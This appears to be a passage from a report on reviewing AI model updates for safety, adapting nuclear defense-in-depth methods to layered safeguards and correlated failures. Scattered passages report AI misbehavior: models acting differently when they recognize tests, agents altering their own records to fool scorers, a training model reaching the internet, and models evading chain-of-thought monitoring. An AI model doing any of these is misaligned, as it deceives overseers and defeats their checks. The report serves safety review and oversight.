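The number of near misses a company finds also depends on how hard it looks for them. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues. Reports may rise after such a change even if the models are no more dangerous. A reviewer who compares B's near misses during internal use with A's should count only those that the same detection methods would have found in either version, and should adjust for how much people used each one.

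### Forecasting rare behavior

Some dangerous responses are too rare to appear in tests but become likely across millions of conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to predict them from a smaller sample. For each request in the sample, the researchers estimate the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful response. This can reveal a danger even if the response never appears, because a developer can calculate the probability that a model assigns to a given text. The researchers then use the highest probabilities in the sample to extrapolate how the maximum rises as the number of requests grows.

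In this invented example, the developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the others:

| Number of requests | Highest chance that any one of them produces the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 100 |
| 100 million (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

The number of zeros halves each time the number of requests rises a hundredfold. In a test of 10,000 requests, the developer would probably see no harmful answers, but the trend suggests that some users would get one after release.

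Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. The forecasts covered several kinds of behavior, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts by the model to gain power. The last row of the example is outside that range, at 10,000 times beyond the measured data. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the sample, so a newly discovered jailbreak could make a forecast far too low. For a change review, the developer should make forecasts for A and B from the same requests. If B's curve rises faster, B may be more dangerous at full scale even though both passed the ordinary test.

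A developer can also search for rare failures directly. OpenAI uses AI agents that look for situations in which a model misbehaves and adapt each attempt to the model's response. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. This kind of search can show that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen in ordinary use, because the agents look for unusual situations.

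### What a staged rollout can show

A staged rollout produces the first evidence from real users. It is very good at finding common problems and very poor at measuring serious misuse. If 1% of the illustrative service's traffic goes to B for a week, the expected number of serious attempts is:

200 × 0.01 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.04

At 1% of traffic, B would receive one serious attempt every six months on average, so it would receive none in about 96% of weeks, whatever its safeguards were like. Even if the developer split all its users evenly between A and B, each version would receive only 100 serious attempts a year. Comparing the refusals would then take about a year, and comparing the classifiers would take nearly 60 years, because only ten attempts a year would reach A's classifier.

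These figures assume that attackers are spread evenly across users. An attacker who wants early access to B can open many accounts. With 100 accounts and a 1% chance of selection for each, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one into the first stage. Limiting the first stage to trusted customers prevents this, and OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. But the developer then learns even less about how well B's safeguards withstand attack.

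Common problems appear quickly in a staged rollout. If a service handles 100 million conversations a week and sends 1% of them to the new version, a fault that affects 1 conversation in 10,000 will occur about 100 times in the first week. A staged rollout is therefore a good way to measure false alarms, crashes and obvious changes in behavior, provided someone is looking for them. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update went through a small trial and was still released to everyone. Assigning users at random to the old or new version during the same week also helps, because a news story or school holiday then affects both groups equally.

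A developer can use each stage to check that the monitors receive all of B's traffic and that it can withdraw B. It can also have its own testers attack B through ordinary accounts. If they made 200 attempts in a week, they would supply as much evidence about the layers as a year of real attacks, though only about the methods they thought to try. The developer should decide before the rollout which results would stop it, because a week without incidents will otherwise look like a success.

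### Models that recognize tests

Most of this evidence depends on B behaving in tests as it does in real use. Suppose a model always refuses harmful requests when it recognizes a test. In an invented example, A answers 6% of harmful requests in real use and recognizes 20% of tests, while B answers 10% and recognizes 60%. Their measured miss rates are:

A: 6% × (1 − 0.2) = 4.8%

B: 10% × (1 − 0.6) = 4%

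B looks safer than A even though B's true miss rate is much higher. More tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The comparison is reliable only if both versions recognize tests equally often and respond to them in the same way.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how someone would score them respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, the opposite of what it had expected. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them. A reviewer therefore can't correct B's test results simply by assuming that B behaves worse in real use. The developer has to measure the difference between tests and real use for each version.

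Models can also tamper with the evidence. METR examined transcripts from the July 2026 incident and found that agents had researched how to alter their own records because they believed a scorer would read them. According to Henry, roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out better ones it had missed. Replays that rely on those records are therefore weaker evidence. The remedy is to store logs where the model can't reach them and compare them with independent network records.

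Replaying real conversations removes some of the clues found in hand-written tests, but OpenAI warns that errors in the simulated tools can still reveal that the model is being tested. More capable models are better at noticing such clues, so a test that looked realistic to A may not look realistic to B. A reviewer can check each version's reasoning for signs that it recognized the test, then compare results from runs with and without those signs, though a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

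Another option is to examine the model's internal activity for signs that it treats tests differently from real use. Henry argues that such methods are harder for a model to defeat than tests of its behavior. But the methods are still new, and Diario TI reported that OpenAI was still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

If B recognizes that it is being tested, its behavior may change, which can distort measurements of its refusals, its skill at dangerous tasks and its conduct as an agent. A classifier that screens users' messages is a separate program, so its miss rate on a fixed set of messages doesn't depend on whether B recognizes the test. If the developer can't establish how B behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, it should use a higher miss rate for B's refusals. In the illustrative update, that rate can rise only to about 31% before the added risk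 passes 0.001 and the update leaves the middle band.

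## Checking that no layer of safeguards has been weakened too far

Version B adds 0.0006 severe events a year, which puts it in the middle illustrative band. The estimate would be the same if B refused nothing and its classifiers missed 0.5% of harmful requests instead of 2%. Only the product of the miss rates affects the total, so the estimate may not reveal the loss of one layer if another is very strong.

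No estimate includes failures that nobody foresaw, like the ones that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model in July 2026. Another layer of safeguards might still stop such a failure. Ee and colleagues recommend layers that cover many parts of a system in several ways, rather than just a stronger first line of defense.

Relying on one layer also means that a mistake about that layer has a larger effect on the risk. If the classifiers' true miss rate were one percentage point higher than estimated in testing, the risk would rise by 0.0002 a year under A and by 0.0008 under B.

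### Seven questions from the reactor guide

The NRC counts four layers of defence at a reactor: a design that avoids trouble, systems that prevent core damage, containment of radioactive material, and measures to protect the public, such as evacuation. The NRC's guide lists seven considerations for judging how a change affects these layers. The operator has to address all seven, but where the change doesn't affect one, a brief explanation of why is enough. The questions about AI in the table are an adaptation that the NRC has not endorsed.

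| What a reactor operator should preserve | Equivalent question about an AI update |
|---|---|
| A reasonable balance among the layers | Has any layer become so weak that it no longer gives acceptable protection? |
| Capable design features, without too much reliance on procedures | Does the update replace a built-in protection with something staff have to do? |
| Redundancy, independence and diversity, in proportion to the danger | For the most dangerous requests, do several layers still work separately and in different ways? |
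| Defenses against common-cause failure | Does the update create a new way for several layers to fail together, or make an old one more likely? |
| Multiple barriers against the release of radioactive material | Does dangerous help still have to pass several barriers on every route, including tools and the programming interface? |
| Defenses against human error | Does the update give staff harder decisions, more alerts or less time? |
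| The intent of the plant's design criteria | Does each safeguard still do the job that the safety case gives it? |

The NRC judges "reasonable balance" by comparing each layer with its condition before the change, and says explicitly that the layers needn't be equally strong. Version A's refusals miss 10% of harmful attempts, its classifiers 5% and its account monitoring 20%, and these differences are acceptable. A change fails if it weakens a layer so much that the layer no longer provides an acceptable level of defence. The operator may use risk estimates to support its assessment but can't rely on them alone.

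The NRC also allows operators to change the existing arrangement. For example, an operator can weaken one defense against common-cause failure if it adds another to compensate. In its guide, the NRC presumes that the plant had enough defense in depth to begin with, and an operator that discovers otherwise has to correct the problem. An AI developer can't presume this so easily. If version A already depended too much on its classifiers, showing that version B is no worse would not be enough.

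For B, the first question is the most serious, because its refusals miss 25% of harmful attempts, compared with 10% for A. The last question also needs attention, because if A's safety case says that refusals stop 90% of harmful attempts, the developer can't carry that claim over to B. The answer to the question about human error depends on how the new classifier achieves its lower miss rate. If it does so by flagging more messages, staff will have more alerts to read and less time for each. Independence and common-cause failure need separate tests, because they can't be judged from the miss rates alone.

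### Built-in protections and procedures

The NRC prefers equipment to procedures. It lets operators use inspections, training or manual actions to make up for weaker equipment, but they must show that this reliance isn't excessive. It may be excessive if a procedure replaces an engineered way of performing a safety function, or if a lapse in the procedure could stop the equipment from working. The NRC is more lenient about temporary arrangements if they are rare, or brief enough given how serious the problem is.

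Suppose B's developer offers to make up for the weaker refusals by having more staff read account-monitoring alerts. If this cut that layer's miss rate from 20% to 8%, the two layers together would let through the same share as before:

0.25 × 0.08 = 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

The extra staff are less reliable than the refusals they are meant to replace. Refusals work at night and during a hiring freeze, whereas a backlog of alerts can build up without any visible failure. A reviewer could reasonably accept the extra staff for two weeks while the developer retrains B, but using them as a permanent substitute would rely too much on procedure.

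A developer can also build a procedure into the system. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops models in the company's research infrastructure. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if Control Room itself goes down. The stop works even if researchers haven't written a shutdown function into their own programs, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

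Someone still has to decide to use the stop. The same report says that OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work after a model in training reached the internet in September 2026, even though a person had quickly begun checking the alert. If most of that time went on deciding what to do, a stop that takes 35 seconds would have saved little of it.

### Removing one layer at a time

A reviewer can measure how much depends on each layer by assuming that it fails completely and recalculating the risk. In the illustrative example, this means setting that layer's miss rate to 1 and leaving the other factors alone. With the classifiers gone, the results are:

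Version A: 200 × 0.10 × 1 × 0.20 × 0.005 = 0.02

Version B: 200 × 0.25 × 1 × 0.20 × 0.008 = 0.08

| Layer that fails completely | Risk under A | Risk under B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.0016 |
| Refusals | 0.01 | 0.0064 |
| Classifiers | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Account monitoring | 0.005 | 0.008 |

In normal operation, 0.2 attempts a year get past all the layers under either version. Without the classifiers, 4 would get through each year under A and 10 under B. B's help would also be more useful to attackers, so its risk is 1.6 times A's when all the layers work and four times A's when the classifiers fail.

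Nuclear engineers call the ratio of these two risks the risk achievement worth. It is an importance measure, a number that shows how much the total depends on one part of a system:

importance of a layer = risk with the layer removed ÷ risk with the layer working

The classifiers' importance rises from 20 under A to 50 under B, while the refusals' importance falls from 10 to 4. A failure would do the most damage in the layer with the highest importance, so that layer most needs protection against accidents and tampering.

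The ratio can mislead a reviewer who is comparing versions. If the developer put the new classifier on version A and changed nothing else, the classifiers' importance would also rise to 50, but only because the normal risk had fallen to 0.0004. The risk without classifiers would still be 0.02, so the other layers would be no weaker. To judge whether an update has weakened those layers, the reviewer should therefore compare the risks in the table, which show that they did become weaker in B.

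The length of a failure matters too. Suppose the classifiers stopped working for two weeks before anyone noticed, about as long as one of Anthropic's access paths went without its biological classifiers. The risk during those two weeks would be about 0.0008 under A and about 0.003 under B, nearly twice the risk of a whole normal year. Both figures assume that attackers don't find out. If they did, the number of attempts would rise.

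The developer should also run this test in practice by switching off each layer in turn in a closed test environment and attacking what remains. Published results rarely separate the layers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports on attempts to extract a model's private reasoning, which an attacker could use to train another model. On average, 54.0% of attacks worked on GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, compared with 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. OpenAI's approach combines model training, classifiers and protections in the programming interface, so the result doesn't show whether all of them improved or one now stops nearly all the attacks.

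### A minimum standard for each layer

The removal test suggests a standard with two parts. All its numbers are illustrative.

1. No layer may miss more than one and a half times the share of harmful attempts that it missed in the last fully reviewed version. Starting from A, the limits are 15% for refusals, 7.5% for classifiers and 30% for account monitoring.
2. If any one layer fails completely, the risk must stay below 0.001 during the time the developer would need to notice the failure and repair it.

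For the second part, suppose the developer can show that it would find and repair a dead layer within ten days. The highest acceptable yearly rate with a layer removed is then:

0.001 ÷ (10 ÷ 365) ≈ 0.037

Version A passes, since its worst result is 0.02. Version B fails both parts. Its refusals miss 25%, above the 15% limit, and its risk without classifiers is 0.08.

The developer could fix this in several ways, such as restoring B's refusals to A's miss rate of 10%. The risk without classifiers would then be 0.032, B would pass both parts, and its total risk would fall to 0.00064, below A's. Repairing classifiers faster would not be enough on its own. If the developer could repair a dead classifier within four days, B would pass the second part, but its refusals would still be too weak.

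Without the first part, a developer could let refusals weaken almost completely as long as it improved account monitoring enough. Without the second, it could release a much more capable model behind the same safeguards, and a single failure would then do far more harm. The starting point for the first part shouldn't move just because a version passes, or 10% could become 15% and then 22.5% over two reviews. A reviewer who lets it move should have to justify the new limit separately.

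Some changes will be worth making even though they break the first part. Refusals can block harmless requests along with dangerous ones, so a developer might want the model to discuss chemistry freely and a classifier to block only the dangerous details. The developer should then have to replace the refusals with a separate protection and retest the whole system. A better score on the existing classifier wouldn't be enough, because the system would still have one protection fewer.

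### How OpenAI shifts its reliance between layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes four layers:

- alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developer intends
- security and sandboxing, which limit the files, tools and networks that the model can reach
- blocking safeguards, which judge requests and actions and stop dangerous ones
- monitoring and response, which look for abnormal behavior and let people intervene

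Refusals belong mostly to the first layer, classifiers to the third and account monitoring to the fourth. Version A's example includes no sandboxing because it concerns a person who wants information rather than a model that could break out.

OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages, as 日本時事新聞 sets out:

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
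| Internal use | Employees' everyday work, outside the isolated environments | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Use by individuals and organizations outside the company | Alignment, classifiers and investigations after the event |

OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without internet access. It isolates them with three barriers: sandboxes with limited permissions, virtual machines, and a boundary around the whole network. When employees then start using a model for their work, they may give it access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before allowing this, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, and applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as in the public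 product.

This is a real example of layers that are balanced without being equally strong. Moving a model from one stage to the next needs a review even if its weights stay the same, because the move deliberately removes most of the isolation and so puts the layer-removal test into practice. OpenAI requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move. To justify the move, the reviewer needs good evidence for alignment and monitoring in particular, because those layers must make up for the lost isolation.

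After release, OpenAI can also monitor for misuse across many accounts, which would reveal a user who spreads a project over several of them. But nobody can take back dangerous information once the model has provided it, so the earlier layers still have to prevent more of the misuse.

### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read it for signs of bad intentions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI calls this ease of detection monitorability.

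In September 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" from earlier models, as quoted by Gizmodo. One set of tests measured how well a model can control its written reasoning when told to, an ability OpenAI considers undesirable because it makes the reasoning text less trustworthy. For reasoning of a certain length, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

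Astra also writes out less of its reasoning than its predecessors did. According to TVN24's *Modele AI coraz trudniej monitorować. "Wypływamy na nieznane wody"*, OpenAI said the change was not deliberate. A reviewer who checked only the safeguards the developer meant to change would therefore have missed it.

Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who led Redwood Research's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, as saying that the inquiry would have been much harder without transcripts of the models' reasoning. A less readable chain of thought weakens this layer, making incidents harder to detect as they happen and harder to investigate afterwards.

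OpenAI pointed to several compensating improvements, the most important of which was in alignment. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and the worrying results came largely from tests in which researchers had instructed the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as Sol. OpenAI also reported better resistance to jailbreaks.

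The company also strengthened monitoring. It promised more checks of the chain of thought, but these can only partly make up for the chain of thought becoming less informative. Monitors that inspect the model's internal activity are a better substitute, since they don't need the model to write anything down. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, after deciding in August that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

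This evidence shows that OpenAI compensated for the weaker layer, but not that it compensated enough. Fewer flags can mean better behavior or poorer detection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitors catch 80% of cases, while Astra misbehaves 80 times and they catch 50%. Flags would fall by half, from 80 to 40, but misbehavior would fall by only a fifth. OpenAI's result would be more convincing with an estimate of how many cases its monitors missed for each model.

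Tests of alignment also have limits. OpenAI says that its fixed evaluations mostly examine known kinds of misbehavior, but a layer meant to compensate for weaker monitoring also has to prevent unknown kinds. At least one outside result is hard to reconcile with treating alignment as a layer that had clearly become stronger, though the result depends heavily on the wording of the task. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would attack targets outside their assigned task in simulated networks. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, Financial Express reported. Astra did so much less often when the instructions stated that everything not listed was off limits.

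The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognizing evaluations. It performed about as well as the earlier model on most alignment tests. OpenAI also found that jailbreak resistance had declined, and adjusted the model's refusals in response. So monitoring had weakened again, alignment had not visibly improved to offset this, and the alignment tests had become harder to trust.

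Outsiders may soon provide better evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that METR would assess alignment and monitoring separately. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
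- strong tests do not bring out such behavior
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- their reasoning would reveal it if they did

Examining the claims separately is useful because the last one concerns the layer that weakened. If Apollo finds that the reasoning would not reveal subversion, the third claim will also need other evidence, since models could have attempted subversion unnoticed. The evaluators had not yet published their reports, so it was still unknown whether Astra's layers were in balance.

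### Whether "balance" is too vague to enforce

A critic could say that words like "reasonable," "significant" and "excessive" let a reviewer reach any conclusion. A developer can't know in advance whether it will pass, and a determined one can always argue that its remaining layers are good enough. The NRC has had the same problem. Its commissioners told staff in 2011 and again in 2016 to describe defence in depth more precisely, which led to the current guide. But the NRC's advisory committee found that the 2026 proposal to let operators approve more changes themselves still gave too little guidance on the subject.

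However, a reviewer can find that a particular change has damaged the balance without having a general definition of balance. The NRC compares a plant before and after a change, layer by layer, and makes the operator explain each answer. A developer that wrote "B's refusals remain adequate" would have to say why missing 25% is adequate when the last approved version missed 10%, and the reviewer could then reject that specific claim.

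AI developers can go further than the NRC by attaching numbers to some layers, as in the minimum standard above. There is some support for doing this with monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for chain-of-thought monitorability. In November, OpenAI proposed that the industry agree on capability thresholds that developers could pass only by showing they had sufficient safeguards. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the criteria for the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. That would amount to a minimum standard for the monitoring layer.

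The criticism remains strong for alignment, which has no agreed measure comparable to a miss rate. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is difficult to make AI safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The reviewer therefore has to rely on judgment, and the fairest way to limit it is to put the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that wants better alignment to make up for weaker monitoring should have to show the improvement with evidence that doesn't come from the weakened monitors.

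## Testing whether the layers can fail together

Every estimate of version B's risk so far has multiplied the miss rates of its refusals, classifiers and account monitoring. This is valid only if each layer's miss rate holds for the attempts that reach that layer. A rate measured on harmful requests in general can be used only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely. If the requests that get past B's refusals are also unusually hard for its classifiers to recognize, the classifiers will miss more than 2% of them.

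### What a shared weakness does to the estimate

Suppose 10% of the attempts that defeat the refusals also defeat the classifiers for the same reason, such as a language that both layers rarely met in training. The classifiers miss all of those attempts and their usual share of the rest:

Version A: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.145

Version B: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118

Putting these rates into the illustrative risk model gives:

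Version A: 200 × 0.10 × 0.145 × 0.20 × 0.005 = 0.0029

Version B: 200 × 0.25 × 0.118 × 0.20 × 0.008 ≈ 0.0094

The increment rises from 0.0006 to 0.0065 severe events a year, so a change that was in the middle band becomes one the developer would not normally consider. B was 1.6 times as risky as A and is now more than three times as risky. The new classifier does nothing about the shared weakness, so it now cuts the miss rate by only 19%, down from 60%. B's weaker refusals still let two and a half times as many attempts reach the classifier.

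Much smaller shares also matter:

| Share of refusal failures that also defeat the classifiers | Risk under A | Risk under B | Increment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0010 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5% | 0.0011 | 0.0020 | 0.0009 |
| 1% | 0.0012 | 0.0024 | 0.0012 |
| 10% | 0.0029 | 0.0094 | 0.0065 |

The update leaves the middle band when the share reaches about 0.7%, or one attempt in 150. If the 10% also got past account monitoring, the risk would be about 0.011 under A and 0.041 under B, both above the ceiling of 0.01 on total risk.

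Reliability engineers' standard measure for this is the beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes it as the probability that a common cause disables the other channels too. In the example it is 10%. The US nuclear industry keeps a database of common-cause failures to help estimate such figures, but AI developers have no comparable record.

### Why layers fail together

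Engineers first used redundancy against physical wear. Two pumps seldom wear out on the same day, so a spare helps a great deal. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same conclusion doesn't automatically hold for software, whose failures come from mistakes in the design. Layers of AI safeguards can share such mistakes in several ways:

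- **Training data.** Models learn from large collections of internet text that overlap heavily, which *RAL2M* (2026) identifies as a source of dependence between them. If a developer also trains the refusals and the classifiers on the same set of harmful requests, both will lack practice with whatever the set leaves out.
- **A single base model in two roles.** A developer may build the monitor from the same model as the assistant. If the assistant doesn't recognize a laboratory procedure as dangerous, the monitor may not either.
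- **Infrastructure.** One service might pass conversations to both the classifiers and account monitoring. If it skips a group of customers by mistake, both layers miss them.
- **Simultaneous updates.** Suppose a developer rewrites its policy on dangerous chemistry and retrains every layer on the new text in the same week. An omission in the policy then reaches all of them at once.

Layers can fail together even if they have nothing in common, because some attempts are hard for any safeguard to recognize. Take two unconnected layers that each miss 5% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones. If one case in ten is hard, each layer misses 10% overall, and multiplying gives a joint miss rate of 1%. The true rate is more than three times that:

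0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325

### Programs written separately

The classic evidence comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They tested a method in which several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs every version and takes the majority answer. The method's supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson doubted this, partly because redundant machinery can share design faults too. A single mode of vibration had recently disabled all three parts of a triplicated aircraft system and caused a crash.

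Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on another million tests and checked the results against a thoroughly tested reference program.

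Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, about two would have been shared, but 325 were. Some of the common mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry. For example, more than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true if the angle is 180 degrees.

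The experiment used a single small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper claimed only that redundant programs may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, not that redundancy is useless.

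In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested whether programs written by language models fail together, using twelve models, 224 problems and five programming languages. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

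### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

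Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A reviewer should therefore allow for the possibility that a monitor shares more errors with B than it did with A.

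These studies are indirect evidence about safeguards. They show that when two models are both wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer, but the risk calculation depends on how often two layers fail on the same case. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so people too would agree on them more often than if they chose at random.

Yang's measurements are closer to what a reviewer needs. They cover checks that review an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before the actions run. One layer used 174 fixed rules to look for patterns in the text, and the others used language models as judges. The study included 1,119 actions, 560 of which the checks were supposed to block.

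| Pair of layers | Miss rates measured separately | Predicted joint miss rate | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. In the earlier example, this corresponds to a shared weakness in about 43% of failures. If refusals and classifiers were that closely linked under both versions, moving to B would add about 0.026 severe events a year. Refusals and classifiers may be less alike than two general-purpose judges, but the comparison shows that 10% is not an extreme assumption.

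The rules and the judge failed together about as often as predicted for independent layers. However, Yang used a fixed set of cases, and a statistical test did not establish independence. On another team's set of cases, pairs of rules and judges were about midway between independence and complete dependence.

### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

A developer may also stack several techniques within the alignment layer, hoping that at least one will work. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail with a probability of 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion, if they fail independently, but it is still 0.1 if they always fail together.

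Dung and Mai then checked seven techniques against seven general failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique might not provide safety. In one, a model learns early in training to pretend to share its developer's aims. In another, judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, so nobody can give the model reliable feedback.

Three of the easiest techniques to add to current training share almost all their failure modes: training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai found five failure modes for training on human ratings, and the other two techniques have all five, so adding them would do little to protect against those failures.

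Other combinations looked more promising, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering changes the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai concluded that each could cover most of the other's weaknesses, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. Almost every technique they examined, including these two, could fail if a model generalized from its training in a dangerous way.

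The analysis rests on argument rather than experiment, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. It identifies conditions in which a technique might fail but doesn't estimate how likely they are. It also leaves out monitoring. Reviewers can use it to stop a developer from counting three similar training methods as three layers.

### How to measure dependence

The most direct test measures each layer on the cases that the previous one missed. If testers make 1,000 attempts on B, about 250 should get past its refusals. The classifiers would miss about 5 of those at a rate of 2%, but about 30 with the 10% shared weakness. Testers should do the same for A, because each version may share different weaknesses with the classifiers. If only B had the 10% shared weakness, the increment would be 0.0084 instead of 0.0065.

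Few attempts would be left for testing account monitoring. The developer can therefore let the test attempts continue after a layer would have stopped them, and record each layer's decision. It can then compare any two layers using the formula that Nogueira and colleagues adapted from the earlier work on independent programs:

expected shared failures = F₁ × F₂ ÷ T

Here F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of attempts each layer misses, and T is the total number of attempts. If the refusals miss 250 of 1,000 attempts, the classifiers miss 20, and the layers fail independently, they should share about 5 misses. Fifteen shared misses would mean the layers fail together three times as often as expected. When B refuses, it gives no harmful answer, so this method cannot show whether a classifier that screens answers would have caught one.

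Layers may fail together because they share a fault or because they both struggle with hard cases. The cause matters for choosing a remedy but not for estimating the risk. Yang tried to separate the two causes of joint failure among the judges and found that difficulty could account for 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on the method. A reviewer should therefore be wary of any precise claim about why layers fail together.

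A test of the whole system can reveal connections between layers that tests of pairs miss. If the layers failed independently under B, 0.1% of attempts, or 3 out of 3,000, would get past all three. With the 10% overlap, about 18 would get through. The developer still needs the separate tests, because a bad overall result doesn't show which layer to repair.

Even if B's classifiers missed only 5 of the 250 attempts that got past its refusals, their true miss rate on such attempts could still be as high as about 4.2%, at 95% confidence. B would then add about 0.0024 a year, well into the highest band, if A's risk stayed at 0.001. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

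The reviewer therefore needs a cautious default. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several AI models approve actions jointly, treats models from one family as highly or even completely dependent unless better evidence is available. For B, complete dependence would mean that the classifiers stop nothing that gets past the refusals, and the risk would be 0.08. That is probably too pessimistic, since even Yang's two judges each caught about half of what the other missed. A more practical rule is to use the highest degree of dependence that the tests haven't ruled out.

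### Tracing what the layers share

Tests can't cover every shared failure, particularly in infrastructure, so the developer also needs a record of what each layer depends on. The record should list each layer's base model, training data, written policy, computing services, log sources, responsible team and date of last update. Any entry that appears under two layers is a possible common cause of failure.

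The NRC's guide recommends a similar qualitative check, even when an operator's risk model already includes some common-cause failures. The guide distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling factor, the feature that exposes several components to that cause. If two generators stand in the same basement, a flood is the cause and their shared location is the coupling factor. An operator can build a flood wall, move one generator or do both. The NRC's four questions about a change can be adapted to an AI update as follows.

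| What the NRC asks about a change | Equivalent question about an AI update | What to look for in version B |
|---|---|---|
| Does it introduce a new cause without a defense? | Could something new disable several layers at once? | A new service that runs both the classifiers and account monitoring |
| Does it make an existing cause more likely? | Will a known shared weakness now matter more often? | Requests that the classifiers already missed and that B no longer refuses |
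| Does it introduce a new coupling factor without a defense? | Do the layers now share a model, data or policy that they didn't share before? | A new classifier built from B's own base model |
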